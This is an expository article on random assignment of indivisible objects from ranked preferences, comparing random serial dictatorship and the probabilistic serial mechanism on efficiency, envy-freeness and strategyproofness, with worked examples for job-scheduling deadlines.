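# Strategyproof random assignment from ordinal preferences: which mechanisms work when agents share a ranking and when any ranking is allowed

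## The problem, the two leading mechanisms and the properties asked of them

In economic theory, random assignment is the problem of distributing indivisible objects among people, called agents, who cannot pay for them. Each agent wants at most one object and ranks the objects from best to worst. An authority collects the rankings and decides who gets what, using chance where the rankings conflict. Economists also call this the assignment problem or house allocation. Standard applications include student rooms, places in public schools, office space and time slots on a shared machine. A mechanism is a fixed rule that turns reported rankings into an outcome. Theorists ask whether any mechanism can give agents no reason to lie, waste nothing and still be fair. The answer depends heavily on how far the agents' rankings may differ.

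### Why lotteries, and why only rankings

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, posed the problem in its modern form. Their examples were seats on legislative committees, college dormitories and dwellings for urban homesteaders. People usually use money to find out who wants a thing most, but Hylland and Zeckhauser took it as given that society does not accept this in these cases. Budish, Che and colleagues (2013), in *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*, mention two reasons why money may be ruled out: people object morally to trading things such as human organs, and prices tend to favour the wealthiest over the most deserving.

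Without money, a deterministic rule has no fair way to assign an object that several agents want most. If two agents both prefer object a to object b, they have equal claims to a, but only one can get it. *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (Basteck and Ehlers, 2026) notes that if all agents have the same favourite, a fair deterministic assignment must leave it unused. A coin toss makes the two-agent case fair. Basteck and Ehlers see randomness as partly making up for the lack of prices, because probability, unlike a room or a school place, can be divided.

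In almost all the mechanisms in use, agents report only a ranking, which shows that they prefer a to b but not by how much. Hashimoto, Hirata and colleagues (2014), in *Two axiomatic approaches to the probabilistic serial mechanism*, list the usual reasons: people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, ranking mechanisms are simpler to run, and real institutions already use them. The restriction has a drawback, discussed below under efficiency.

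### From a table of probabilities to an actual draw

The agents are numbered 1, 2, …, n and the objects are labelled a, b, c and so on. A random assignment is a table P with one row per agent and one column per object, where the entry p(i, x) is the probability that agent i receives object x. No row or column may sum to more than one. When there are as many objects as agents and every agent receives one, all rows and columns sum to exactly one. If the numbers differ, we can add dummy agents or objects to make the table square.

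It is not obvious that such a table describes anything an authority could carry out. Take two agents and two objects:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The authority has to draw a whole assignment. If each agent drew separately from their own row, both would draw a with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and both would draw b with the same probability, so the draw would fail with probability 4/9. The authority can roll a die and give a to agent 1 and b to agent 2 on one to four, and the reverse on five or six. Each agent then gets each object with the probability in the table, and the two never get the same object.

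The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem states that every square table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns all sum to one is a weighted average of ordinary assignments. The weights are the probabilities of a lottery over those assignments. Hylland and Zeckhauser gave a procedure for the draw. It starts at any entry strictly between zero and one. That entry's row must contain another such entry, since the row sums to one, and the procedure moves there. It then moves to another such entry in the same column, which must exist for the same reason, and keeps alternating between rows and columns until the path closes into a loop. Next, it adds an amount to every second entry of the loop and subtracts the same amount from the others, which leaves the row and column sums unchanged. The amount is just large enough to bring some entry to zero. A weighted coin decides which set of alternate entries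 increases and which decreases, with weights that make the expected change in every entry zero. Each round removes at least one positive entry, so after finitely many rounds an ordinary assignment remains.

The theorem covers limits on rows and columns, but not every other rule an authority might add. Budish and colleagues give a small counterexample. Suppose two agents each have an even chance of getting object a or object b, and an added rule requires that either agent 1 gets b or agent 2 gets a, but not both. The table meets this rule on average, but every actual assignment breaks it, because agent 1 gets b exactly when agent 2 gets a.

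### Comparing lotteries when only rankings are known

With rankings alone, the authority cannot say in general whether an agent prefers one lottery to another. An even chance of the best and the worst object may or may not beat the middle one for sure. Some comparisons hold regardless, though, and stochastic dominance picks these out. For agent i and object x, let F_i(x, P) be the probability that i gets x or something i likes at least as much:

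F_i(x, P) = Σ p(i, y), with the sum over all objects y that i likes at least as much as x.

Agent i's lottery in P stochastically dominates the one in Q if

F_i(x, P) ≥ F_i(x, Q) for every object x,

and it does so strictly if at least one of these inequalities is strict. For an agent who ranks a, b, c in that order, the lottery (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) dominates (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), because the running totals 1/2, 3/4, 1 are nowhere below 1/3, 2/3, 1. It neither dominates nor loses to (1/4, 3/4, 0), whose totals are 1/4, 1, 1.

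The definition earns its place through a link to expected utility. Number the objects from the agent's best to worst, give them utilities u_1 ≥ u_2 ≥ … ≥ u_n, and write F_k for the running total at the k-th object. Rearranging the sum gives

expected utility = u_n + (u_1 − u_2)F_1 + (u_2 − u_3)F_2 + … + (u_{n−1} − u_n)F_{n−1}.

None of the brackets is negative, so a lottery with higher running totals gives at least as high an expected utility for any utilities that fit the ranking. Conversely, if a lottery has a lower k-th total, an agent who values the top k objects at nearly one and the rest at nearly zero will prefer the other lottery. One lottery therefore dominates another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under all utilities that fit the ranking. Many papers add the prefix "sd" to the names of properties based on dominance.

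### Efficiency

A deterministic assignment is Pareto efficient if no other assignment makes some agent better off and none worse off. Random assignments have two versions of this property. A random assignment is ex post efficient if some lottery over only Pareto efficient assignments produces its table of probabilities. It is ordinally efficient if no other table stochastically dominates its table for all agents, with a strict gain for at least one.

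Ordinal efficiency implies ex post efficiency. If a lottery puts weight on an assignment that is not Pareto efficient, replacing that assignment with one that Pareto dominates it shifts probability towards objects that some agents prefer and makes no agent worse off, so the new table dominates the old. The converse fails with four or more agents. In *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments*, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez give an example in which agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, d while agents 3 and 4 rank b, a, d, c. Agents 1 and 4 each get a or c with probability 1/2, and agents 2 and 3 each get b or d with probability 1/2. A coin toss between (a, b, d, c) and (c, d, b, a), where the letters give the objects of agents 1 to 4 in order, produces this table, and both assignments are Pareto efficient. A coin toss between (a, d, b, c) and (c, b, d, a) produces the same table, but neither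 assignment is efficient because agents 2 and 4 would both gain by swapping. The table is therefore not ordinally efficient.

The definition of ex post efficiency refers to "some lottery" because the table alone does not determine which assignments will occur. The example also shows that an ex post efficient table need not be ordinally efficient, since agents 2 and 4 would both gain, by stochastic dominance, from trading their entire lotteries. With three or fewer agents and no ties, every ex post efficient table is ordinally efficient.

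A still stronger notion, ex ante efficiency, uses the agents' actual utilities, and rankings alone may not be enough to achieve it. Hylland and Zeckhauser consider three agents who all rank a, b, c. Two of them value the objects at 100, 10 and 0, and the third at 100, 80 and 0. Giving everyone an equal chance of each object yields expected utilities of 36⅔, 36⅔ and 60. If the third agent got b for certain and the other two tossed a coin for a, the expected utilities would be 50, 50 and 80, which is better for all three. A mechanism that receives only rankings gets three identical reports here, so it cannot identify the agent who values b at 80. Equal chances are still ordinally efficient, because ordinal efficiency rules out only assignments that can be improved on the basis of the rankings alone.

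### Fairness

Equal treatment of equals, the weaker fairness condition, requires that agents who report the same ranking get equivalent lotteries. With strict rankings, "equivalent" means identical rows. With ties, it means the same total probability for each group of objects that the agents consider equally good. For example, two agents who are indifferent between a and b and rank c last are treated equally if one gets a with probability 1/2, the other gets b with probability 1/2, and each gets c with probability 1/2.

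A random assignment is envy-free if each agent's lottery stochastically dominates every other agent's lottery according to the first agent's ranking. As *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (2025) points out, no agent then envies another under any utilities that fit the reported rankings. Envy-freeness implies equal treatment of equals, because if two agents have the same ranking and each one's lottery dominates the other's, the lotteries must be identical. The converse fails because equal treatment puts no condition on agents whose rankings differ, even by a single swap at the bottom. Basteck and Ehlers describe an intermediate condition, strong equal treatment of equals, under which two agents whose rankings agree from the top down to some object get the same probability of each object down to and including that one.

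Both conditions concern the lottery before the draw. After it, somebody will have the better room.

### Honesty

Hylland and Zeckhauser record an example of the incentive problem at Harvard College. In 1977 the college changed how it assigned freshmen to residence houses to satisfy more first choices. It put the students in a random order and went through all their first choices before considering any second choices. A student whose favourite house was popular had reason to rank a less popular second choice first, giving up a small chance of the favourite for a much larger chance of the second choice. Administrators believed that many students did this.

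A mechanism is strategyproof if, for every agent and whatever the others report, the lottery from a truthful report stochastically dominates the lottery from any other report. In symbols, F_i(x, truth) ≥ F_i(x, lie) for every object x and every lie. Reporting truthfully then maximizes an agent's expected utility for any utilities consistent with their ranking, and the agent doesn't need to guess what the others will report.

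A mechanism is weakly strategyproof if no false report gives an agent a lottery that strictly stochastically dominates the truthful one. Strategyproofness implies this condition and is much stronger, because stochastic dominance often cannot rank two lotteries. Under a weakly strategyproof mechanism, a lie may raise an agent's chance of getting one of its two best objects while lowering its chance of getting the very best, and an agent who values the two almost equally will want to lie. *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule* (2015) describes the weak condition through utilities: every lie fails to help the agent under at least one utility function consistent with the true ranking.

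A profile lists one ranking for each agent. Sethuraman and Ye (2018) point out in *A Note on the Assignment Problem with Uniform Preferences* that efficiency and fairness restrict the outcome at one profile at a time, while strategyproofness links the outcomes at two profiles that differ in one agent's report. Impossibility proofs in this field typically use this difference by showing that efficiency and fairness determine the table at several neighbouring profiles, and that some agent can then gain by changing its report to move from one of these profiles to another.

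### Random serial dictatorship

Random serial dictatorship (RSD), also called random priority, works as follows when rankings have no ties.

1. Draw an order of the agents, all n! orders being equally likely.
2. Give the first agent in the order their best object.
3. Give each later agent, in turn, their best object among those that remain, or nothing if no acceptable object remains.

Take three agents. Agent 1 ranks a, b, c; agent 2 ranks b, a, c; agent 3 ranks b, c, a. The six orders lead to these assignments:

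| Order | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a | b | c |
| 1, 3, 2 | a | c | b |
| 2, 1, 3 | a | b | c |
| 2, 3, 1 | a | b | c |
| 3, 1, 2 | a | c | b |
| 3, 2, 1 | c | a | b |

Across the six orders, agent 1 gets a five times and c once. Agent 2 gets a once, b three times and c twice. Agent 3 gets b and c three times each.

RSD is strategyproof because an agent's report affects neither the order nor what earlier agents pick. In any given order, the same objects therefore remain at the agent's turn whatever the agent reports. The agent receives the remaining object ranked highest in the report, so a truthful report yields an object at least as good as a lie would. Every order in which the lie yields x or better is thus one in which the truth does too, and averaging over the orders gives F_i(x, truth) ≥ F_i(x, lie) for every x, which means that the lottery from reporting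 truthfully stochastically dominates the one from lying.

The mechanism is also ex post efficient. The first agent gets their favourite object and cannot do better. The second gets their favourite of what remains, so they could gain only if the first lost, and so on down the order. Equal treatment holds because, for any two agents with the same ranking, swapping their places in the order swaps their objects, and both orders are equally likely. Hylland and Zeckhauser already noted in 1979 that choosing in random order elicits honest answers from individuals, but that a group that coordinates its lies may gain even where no single agent can. They also noted that ties require a more complicated procedure if the outcome is to remain efficient.

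### Probabilistic serial

*A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) introduced ordinal efficiency and proposed the probabilistic serial mechanism (PS) for arbitrary strict rankings. Crès and Moulin had devised it shortly before for agents who share one ranking. PS builds the table directly, without a random order, by imagining that the agents eat the objects.

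1. Treat each object as one unit of probability.
2. From time zero, let every agent eat from their best object at a speed of one unit per unit of time. Several agents may eat from the same object.
3. When an object runs out, each agent who was eating it moves on to their best object among those with something left.
4. Stop at time one, or earlier for an agent to whom nothing acceptable is left. The amount that agent i has eaten of object x is the probability p(i, x).

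In the same three-agent profile, agent 1 starts on a while agents 2 and 3 share b. At time 1/2, agents 2 and 3 have each eaten half of b, and half of a remains. Agent 2 then joins agent 1 at a, and agent 3 starts on c. Agents 1 and 2 finish a at time 3/4, when agent 1 has eaten 3/4 of it and agent 2 has eaten 1/4. They then join agent 3 at c, and the three split the remaining 3/4 equally, finishing at time 1.

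| | RSD: a | RSD: b | RSD: c | PS: a | PS: b | PS: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Agent 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

PS still needs a final draw, which the loop procedure provides. Take the loop formed by agents 1 and 2 and objects a and c. Shifting probability by 1/4 around the loop in one direction gives agent 1 object a for certain, and a coin toss decides which of agents 2 and 3 gets b and which gets c. Shifting it by 1/4 in the other direction gives every agent an even chance of each of two objects, and a coin toss chooses between (a, b, c) and (c, a, b). The two shifts are the same size, so each direction has probability 1/2. The lottery therefore picks (a, b, c) with probability 1/2, (a, c, b) with probability 1/4 and (c, a, b) with probability 1/4. RSD mixes the same three assignments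 with weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so in this profile the two mechanisms differ only in how often a goes to agent 2 instead of agent 1.

Agent 2 can envy agent 1 under RSD but not under PS. Under RSD, agent 2 has a 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 chance of getting b or a, its two favorite objects, while agent 1's lottery gives a 5/6 chance of getting one of them. Agent 2's lottery therefore does not dominate agent 1's. If agent 2 values b at 10, a at 9 and c at 0, its own lottery is worth 6.5 to it and agent 1's is worth 7.5, so it would rather have agent 1's. Under PS, both agents have a 3/4 chance of getting a or b, which removes the envy. However, agent 1's chance of getting a is 1/12 lower than under RSD, so neither table dominates the other.

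PS is always envy-free when rankings are strict. For any agent i and object x, if the set containing x and everything i prefers to x runs out at time T, then i has eaten only from that set until T. So F_i(x, P) = T, and no other agent can have eaten more than T from the set. If the set does not run out before time one, agent i gets probability one from it.

A similar argument about timing shows that PS is ordinally efficient. Suppose there are as many objects as agents, all objects are acceptable, and another table dominates the PS table. Then some agent gives up a share of an object x_1 and receives more of an object x_2 that it prefers. Since x_2 has only one unit, some other agent must give up a share of x_2, and by dominance that agent receives more of an object x_3 that it prefers to x_2. With finitely many objects, the chain must eventually return to an object it has visited. An agent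 who prefers x_2 to x_1 eats x_1 only after x_2 has run out, so x_2 ran out before x_1. Likewise, x_3 ran out before x_2, and so on along the chain. The repeated object would therefore have run out before itself, which is impossible.

PS is not strategyproof, because an agent can sometimes gain by reporting a false ranking. The known results for strict rankings, with every object acceptable, are as follows.

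| | RSD | PS |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | strategyproof | weakly strategyproof only |
| Efficiency | ex post efficient, sometimes ordinally inefficient | ordinally efficient |
| Fairness | equal treatment of equals, not envy-free | envy-free |

*Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) counts a third mechanism, the popular random assignment rule, among the central ones that work from rankings. But RSD and PS are at opposite ends of the trade-off that most of the theory is about. In *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026) attribute much of RSD's popularity in practice to its three properties in the table: ex post efficiency, equal treatment and strategyproofness.

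### Which rankings are admissible

The entries in that table hold for one preference domain, meaning the set of rankings that agents may have and report. A mechanism has a property on a domain if the property holds at every profile of rankings from that domain, and a lie counts only if the false ranking also belongs to the domain. A smaller domain therefore has fewer profiles where a property could fail and fewer lies to rule out.

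In the strict domain, agents may rank the objects in any order without ties, and they find every object acceptable. For example, one agent may rank a, b, c and another c, b, a. This domain suits the assignment of rooms or schools, where tastes differ.

In a uniform domain all agents order the objects in the same way. Sethuraman and Ye motivate it with a queue of jobs of equal length, where the objects are time slots. No job prefers a later slot to an earlier one, but one job may be indifferent between the second and third slots while another strictly prefers the second. Formally, every agent likes o_1 at least as much as o_2, o_2 at least as much as o_3, and so on, and the only private information is which of these comparisons are strict and which are ties. Bogomolnaia and Moulin, in *A simple random assignment problem with a unique solution*, study the other form of the domain, in which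 the common order has no ties but agents differ in which objects are worse for them than getting nothing, as jobs do when each has its own deadline.

"Uniform" here means that the agents agree on the order, so the domain is severely restricted. It does not mean that all rankings are allowed, nor does it refer to the uniform probability distribution from which RSD draws its order of agents. Terms for large domains also vary. Basteck and Ehlers use "full domain" for all strict rankings in which agents may also refuse objects. Sethuraman and Ye use "full preference domain" for all rankings with or without ties, which Katta and Sethuraman (2004), in *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain*, call the complete domain.

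If a mechanism has certain properties on a large domain, it keeps them on any smaller domain inside it, because each property is a condition on single profiles or pairs of profiles, and the smaller domain has fewer of these to check. So if no mechanism has the properties on the smaller domain, none has them on the larger one. Impossibility results are therefore stronger when they hold on smaller domains, and possibility results are stronger when they hold on larger ones.

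Neither converse holds. According to *Random Assignments On Sequentially Dichotomous Domains*, there are restricted domains on which PS is strategyproof but becomes manipulable when any single ranking is added. If only one mechanism has the properties on some domain, a smaller domain may admit others, because fewer conditions apply there. A larger domain may admit none, but any mechanism that has the properties there must agree with the unique one at every profile of the original domain.

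Applying the rule requires knowing which domains contain which. If the order of the objects is fixed but ties are allowed, each pair of neighbouring objects is either strictly ranked or tied, so there are 2^(n−1) possible rankings of n objects. With braces marking ties, the four rankings of three objects are a, b, c; {a b}, c; a, {b c}; and {a b c}. When agents may refuse objects, "nothing" is ranked like any other object.

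| Domain | Rankings, 3 objects | Rankings, 4 objects | Lies inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with ties | 4 | 8 | all weak rankings |
| Uniform, with refusals | 4 | 5 | strict rankings with refusals |
| Strict | 6 | 24 | all weak rankings; strict rankings with refusals |
| Strict rankings with refusals | 24 | 120 | neither of the other large domains |
| All weak rankings (ties allowed anywhere) | 13 | 75 | neither of the other large domains |

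The uniform domain with ties and the strict domain have only one ranking in common, the shared order with no ties, so neither contains the other. An impossibility proved for the uniform domain with ties also holds for the domain of all weak rankings, which contains it. But it implies nothing about the strict domain, where the profiles used in the proof do not exist. Sethuraman and Ye present their impossibility theorems as strengthened versions of earlier ones for "richer domains", naming both the domain of all weak rankings and the strict domain. This description is exact for the domain of all weak rankings, but the strict domain is richer only in the sense that it has more rankings.

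The uniform domain with refusals can be treated as a special case of the domain with ties, as Sethuraman and Ye also observe. A job gains nothing from any slot after its deadline, so its late slots are all tied at the bottom of its ranking, and it has no other ties. Sethuraman and Ye's domain differs only in also allowing ties higher up.

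## One shared ranking with private deadlines

When all agents rank the objects in the same order and differ only in where they stop accepting them, the probabilistic serial mechanism (PS) is strategyproof, ordinally efficient and envy-free. It is the only ordinally efficient mechanism that is envy-free, and the only ordinally efficient one that is strategyproof and treats equals equally. Because the domain is small, the proofs need little more than counting.

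### Jobs, slots and deadlines

Crès and Moulin (2001), in *Scheduling with Opting Out*, considered a server that processes one job per unit of time. Every job takes one unit and is ready at the start, so the objects are the time slots 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every owner prefers an earlier slot. Each job also has a deadline that only its owner knows. Sethuraman and Ye write the utilities of a job with deadline d as

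u_1 > u_2 > … > u_d > 0, with u_k = 0 for every slot k after d.

The server's manager cannot charge for slots and learns only deadlines from the agents. An agent can opt out and leave without a slot.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin assume that a slot after the deadline is strictly worse than no slot, but they note that their results adapt easily to the case where a late slot is equivalent to no slot. They also mention an application outside scheduling, in which several people share computers ranked by memory size and each person's work needs some minimum amount of memory. The people can divide the time on each computer, so the entries of the table are shares of time and no lottery is needed.

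Write t_i for agent i's deadline and n_k for the number of agents who accept slot k, meaning those with a deadline of k or later. With m slots, an agent has only m + 1 possible reports, from 0 (not even the first slot is worth having) to m. Under RSD, each agent in turn takes or declines the earliest free slot. PS has a simple formula:

p(i, k) = min{1/n_k, 1 − p(i, 1) − … − p(i, k−1)} if k ≤ t_i, and p(i, k) = 0 otherwise.

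Each of the n_k agents who accept slot k gets 1/n_k of it, or whatever the agent still needs to reach a total of one, if that is less. This is the eating procedure from the previous section. All agents start on slot 1, finish it together and move on to slot 2, except those whose deadline has passed. Agents who accept slot k have therefore eaten the same amount of every earlier slot, so they all need the same amount to reach one. They stop at the same moment, when 1/n_1 + 1/n_2 + … reaches one.

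### Four jobs with deadlines 1, 2, 3 and 4

Bogomolnaia and Moulin compare the two mechanisms for four agents, where agent i has deadline i, so n_1 to n_4 are 4, 3, 2 and 1. PS divides slot 1 into quarters, and it divides slot 2 into thirds for agents 2, 3 and 4. Agents 3 and 4 then have 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12 each. Half of slot 3 would take each of them above 1, so each gets only the missing 5/12, and one sixth of the slot is unused. Slot 4 stays empty because agent 4, the only one who accepts it, is already certain to get an earlier slot.

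Under RSD, the first agent in the order gets slot 1, so each agent has a 1/4 chance of it. Slot 2 goes to the next agent in the order other than agent 1. Agent 2 gets it with probability 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/3, where the three terms cover the cases in which agent 1, 3 or 4 took slot 1. Agents 3 and 4 also each get slot 2 with probability 1/3. With probability 1/4, agents 3 and 4 take slots 1 and 2, in either order, and then nobody wants slot 3. Otherwise one of them takes slot 3, with equal chances, so each gets it with probability 3/8. Agent 4 gets slot 4 only if the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, which has probability 1/24.

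| | Slot 1 (both) | Slot 2 (both) | Slot 3: RSD | Slot 3: PS | Slot 4: RSD | Slot 4: PS | Any slot: RSD | Any slot: PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Agent 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7/12 | 7/12 |
| Agent 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/8 | 5/12 | 0 | 0 | 23/24 | 1 |
| Agent 4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/8 | 5/12 | 1/24 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 5/6 | 1/24 | 0 | 67/24 | 68/24 |

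The PS table stochastically dominates the RSD table. Agents 1 and 2 have the same lotteries under both. Agent 3 gains a 1/24 chance of slot 3, and its chances of the other slots stay the same. Agent 4's chance of slot 3 rises by 1/24, and its chance of slot 4 falls by the same amount. The expected number of jobs served rises from 67/24 to 68/24.

Every draw of RSD is Pareto efficient, so the loss must come from how the draws combine. Slot 3 stays idle in six of the 24 orders, and in another order agent 4 has to wait for slot 4. PS avoids both problems by never serving agents 1 and 2 together. Under PS, agents 3 and 4 always occupy two of the first three slots, which leaves only one for agents 1 and 2. RSD serves both agents 1 and 2 with probability 1/12, and each time either agent 3 gets nothing or agent 4 gets slot 4. Agents 1 and 2 each have the same chance of being served under PS as under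 RSD, and only the chance that both are served changes.

PS and RSD sometimes produce the same table. With deadlines 1, 1, 3 and 3, both give every agent 1/4 of slot 1, and give each agent with deadline 3 a further 1/2 of slot 2 and 1/4 of slot 3. They also agree for three agents with deadlines 1, 2 and 3. Crès and Moulin proved that at every profile of deadlines, the PS table either equals the RSD table or dominates it. This result does not extend to arbitrary strict rankings. At the three-agent profile in the previous section, the agents would not unanimously prefer either mechanism's table.

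### What ordinal efficiency requires

In most assignment problems the set of ordinally efficient tables is hard to describe. Here Bogomolnaia and Moulin need four conditions. Let k* be the last slot that anyone has a positive chance of getting. A table is ordinally efficient exactly when

1. no agent has any chance of a slot after their deadline;
2. every slot before k* has an occupant for certain;
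3. every agent with a deadline after k* gets a slot for certain;
4. if slot k* may stay empty, every agent with deadline k* gets a slot for certain too.

If any of these conditions fails, the assignment can be improved. If a slot before k* may stay empty, an agent with some chance of a later slot can shift a little of that chance to the earlier one without hurting anyone else. If an agent with a deadline after k* may be left without a slot, that agent could take slot k* + 1, which is free and acceptable. RSD breaks the second condition in the four-agent example, since slot 3 is filled only three quarters of the time and slot 4 is sometimes used.

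To see that the conditions are enough, suppose a table P meets them and another table Q is at least as good for everyone. Each agent who accepts slot 1 must have at least as high a chance of it in Q as in P. P already assigns all of slot 1 to these agents, so the chances must be equal. The same argument applies to slot 2, and so on up to the slot before k*. At k*, either the slot is also full or everyone who accepts it already has a total probability of one. Agents with later deadlines also have a total of one, so Q cannot give anyone more.

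### Envy-freeness leaves only PS

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's first theorem is that, for any profile of deadlines, PS gives the only table that is both ordinally efficient and envy-free. The theorem covers one profile at a time, so it does not show whether agents have an incentive to report their deadlines truthfully.

The proof first shows that when agents share a ranking, envy-freeness requires any two who accept slot k to have the same chance of getting it. If their chances differed, there would be a first slot where they did. Because the two agents have equal chances of every earlier slot, the one with the smaller chance of this slot would have a lower total chance of getting it or an earlier one. That agent's lottery would therefore not dominate the other's, so that agent would envy the other.

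By efficiency, all slots before the last one in use are full and no agent gets a slot after their deadline, so everyone who accepts one of these full slots k gets exactly 1/n_k of it. Two tables of this kind can therefore differ only in where they stop. Suppose a table P stops before PS does. The two agree on the slots before P's last one, PS gives at least as much of that last slot to everyone who accepts it, and PS also assigns some of a later slot. So PS dominates P, which means P is not efficient.

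Suppose instead that P uses slots after the last one PS uses. Under PS, the agents who accept those later slots have a total of one by its last slot. P gives them at least as much up to that point, because P fills that slot and they share it equally. This leaves them no room for a later slot, so P cannot use one. If the two tables stop at the same slot but give different amounts of it, the one that gives more dominates the other. The two tables must therefore be identical.

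RSD is envy-free on this domain too, although it is not on the strict domain. At each turn, the only slot worth offering is the earliest free one. Take any order in which agent i comes before agent j, and compare it with the order in which they trade places. In both orders, whichever of the two goes first receives the same offer. If both would accept it, each gets that slot in one order and receives the same later offer in the other, which each takes only if it meets their deadline. If i would decline the first offer, everything j gets in either order is too late for i. If only i would accept it, j gets nothing in either order. So i has no reason to prefer j's results across the two orders, and this remains true after averaging over all such pairs.

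So the two mechanisms do equally well on fairness here, and RSD does worse only on efficiency. *On slots' scheduling* (Bogomolnaia, 2023) shows that this efficiency gap disappears when agents' private information is a start date instead of a deadline.

### Strategyproofness with equal treatment also leaves only PS

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's second theorem requires equal treatment of equals, which is a weaker fairness condition than envy-freeness. It shows that PS is the only mechanism that satisfies this condition and is both strategyproof and ordinally efficient.

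Their proof relies on a lemma about ordinally efficient mechanisms. Such a mechanism is strategyproof exactly when any agent who changes their reported deadline from t to t′, while the other reports stay fixed, keeps the same chance of each slot up to the earlier of t and t′.

To see why strategyproofness requires this, suppose the two chances differ at some slot acceptable under both reports, and let k be the first such slot. One report gives a higher running total at k, so if the agent's true deadline is the other one, the truthful lottery does not dominate the lie. Conversely, if the chances agree on all the common slots, lying about the deadline does not help. For example, an agent with deadline 3 who reports 2 keeps the same chances of slots 1 and 2 but gives up any chance of slot 3. If the agent reports 5 instead, it keeps the same chances of slots 1 to 3 and may add some chance of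 slots that come too late.

PS passes this test because an agent's share of slot k depends only on n_1, …, n_k, and changing a deadline from t to t′ does not alter any of these numbers up to the earlier of the two. The harder half of the theorem is that no other mechanism passes. An example with two agents shows how the argument works. If both have deadline 1, efficiency and equal treatment require that each get a 1/2 chance of slot 1. If agent 2's deadline is instead 2, agent 2's chance of slot 1 must still be 1/2 by the lemma. Efficiency then requires that agent 1 get the other 1/2 chance of slot 1 and agent 2 get a 1/2 chance of slot 2, which is the PS table.

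The general proof is by induction on the sum of all deadlines. Fix a profile of deadlines and a mechanism P with the three properties, and assume that P agrees with PS at every profile with a smaller sum.

1. For each deadline d that occurs in the profile, pick one agent with that deadline and lower it to d − 1. The sum falls by one, so P agrees with PS at the new profile.
2. By the lemma, this agent's chances of slots 1 to d − 1 are the same at the old profile as at the new one, under P and also under PS. The two mechanisms therefore give the agent equal chances of these slots at the old profile.
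3. Equal treatment extends this to everyone else with deadline d. Efficiency rules out any chance of a slot after d.
4. The only number still open for each group is its members' common chance of slot d, the last slot they accept.

Efficiency determines these numbers, as in the proof about envy. Every slot before the last one in use must be full, and we know the shares of agents with later deadlines, so we also know what remains for the group with that deadline. If P and PS stopped at different slots, or gave out different amounts of the same last slot, one would dominate the other. Neither can dominate the other because both are efficient, so they coincide.

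Equal treatment is a weak condition, but together with strategyproofness and ordinal efficiency it implies full envy-freeness here. This follows from the lemma, because an agent who extends their deadline must keep the share they would have received under the shorter one.

### What each property contributes

Bogomolnaia and Moulin show by examples that both theorems fail if an assumption is dropped. Without a fairness condition, agents can pick in any fixed order of priority, which is strategyproof and efficient but plainly unfair. Without ordinal efficiency, a constant mechanism that ignores all reports and gives everyone the same lottery satisfies the remaining properties. RSD is a more serious example of the same kind.

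Dropping strategyproofness leaves a mechanism that serves the agents with the shortest deadlines first and draws lots only among agents with equal deadlines. It is ordinally efficient and treats equals equally. With deadlines 1, 2, 3 and 4, it gives each agent the slot at their own deadline and completes all four jobs, whereas PS completes 68/24, or about 2.83, on average. However, agent 4 can gain by reporting deadline 1, which ties them with agent 1 and gives them an even chance of slot 1 instead of the certainty of slot 4. If agent 4 values slot 1 at 10 and slot 4 at 1, this lie raises their expected utility from 1 to 5.

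An ordinally efficient assignment can therefore complete fewer jobs than possible. Ordinal efficiency only rules out assignments that could be changed in a way every agent would accept, and agent 4 would not accept moving from the PS lottery to slot 4 for certain. By the second theorem, a manager who insists on honest reports, ordinal efficiency and equal treatment cannot complete more than 68/24 jobs on average in this example. If the manager cares more about throughput than about the agents' wish to go early, and deadlines are easy to verify, serving the most urgent jobs first looks better than PS.

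Crès and Moulin proved that both PS and RSD are also group strategyproof on this domain, meaning that no set of agents can coordinate false reports so that some of them gain and none loses. For PS, when late slots are strictly worse than nothing, this follows from the formula. Consider the first slot k at which a coordinated lie changes who asks for a share. Everyone's chances of getting the earlier slots are the same as under truthful reports. An agent who falsely drops out at k gets nothing from then on, and so loses the share of k they would have received by reporting truthfully. An agent who falsely stays in at k receives some chance of a slot that comes too late. Either way, a member of the group is worse off. If these agents would have received no share of k anyway, because their shares already added up to one, the lie changes nothing.

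These results require agents to have strict preferences among the slots they accept. Sethuraman and Ye show that both characterizations fail if agents can be indifferent between, say, slots 2 and 3.

### How much RSD loses

On this domain, PS is at least as good as RSD for every agent at every profile, and neither mechanism gives anyone a reason to lie, so the only argument for RSD is practical. According to Crès and Moulin, PS outcomes are easier to compute, but RSD is easier to implement. A manager can run RSD by drawing names from a hat and asking each person in turn, whereas running PS requires computing a table of probabilities and then finding a lottery that reproduces it.

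The gain from switching is also small. Crès and Moulin put it at no more than a couple of percentage points in both relative welfare and the relative number of jobs served. In the four-agent example, PS serves about 1.5 percent more jobs (a ratio of 68/67). In the working-paper version, they conjecture that the relative difference in jobs served never exceeds one twelfth, or 8.33 percent, but this conjecture is not in the published abstract.

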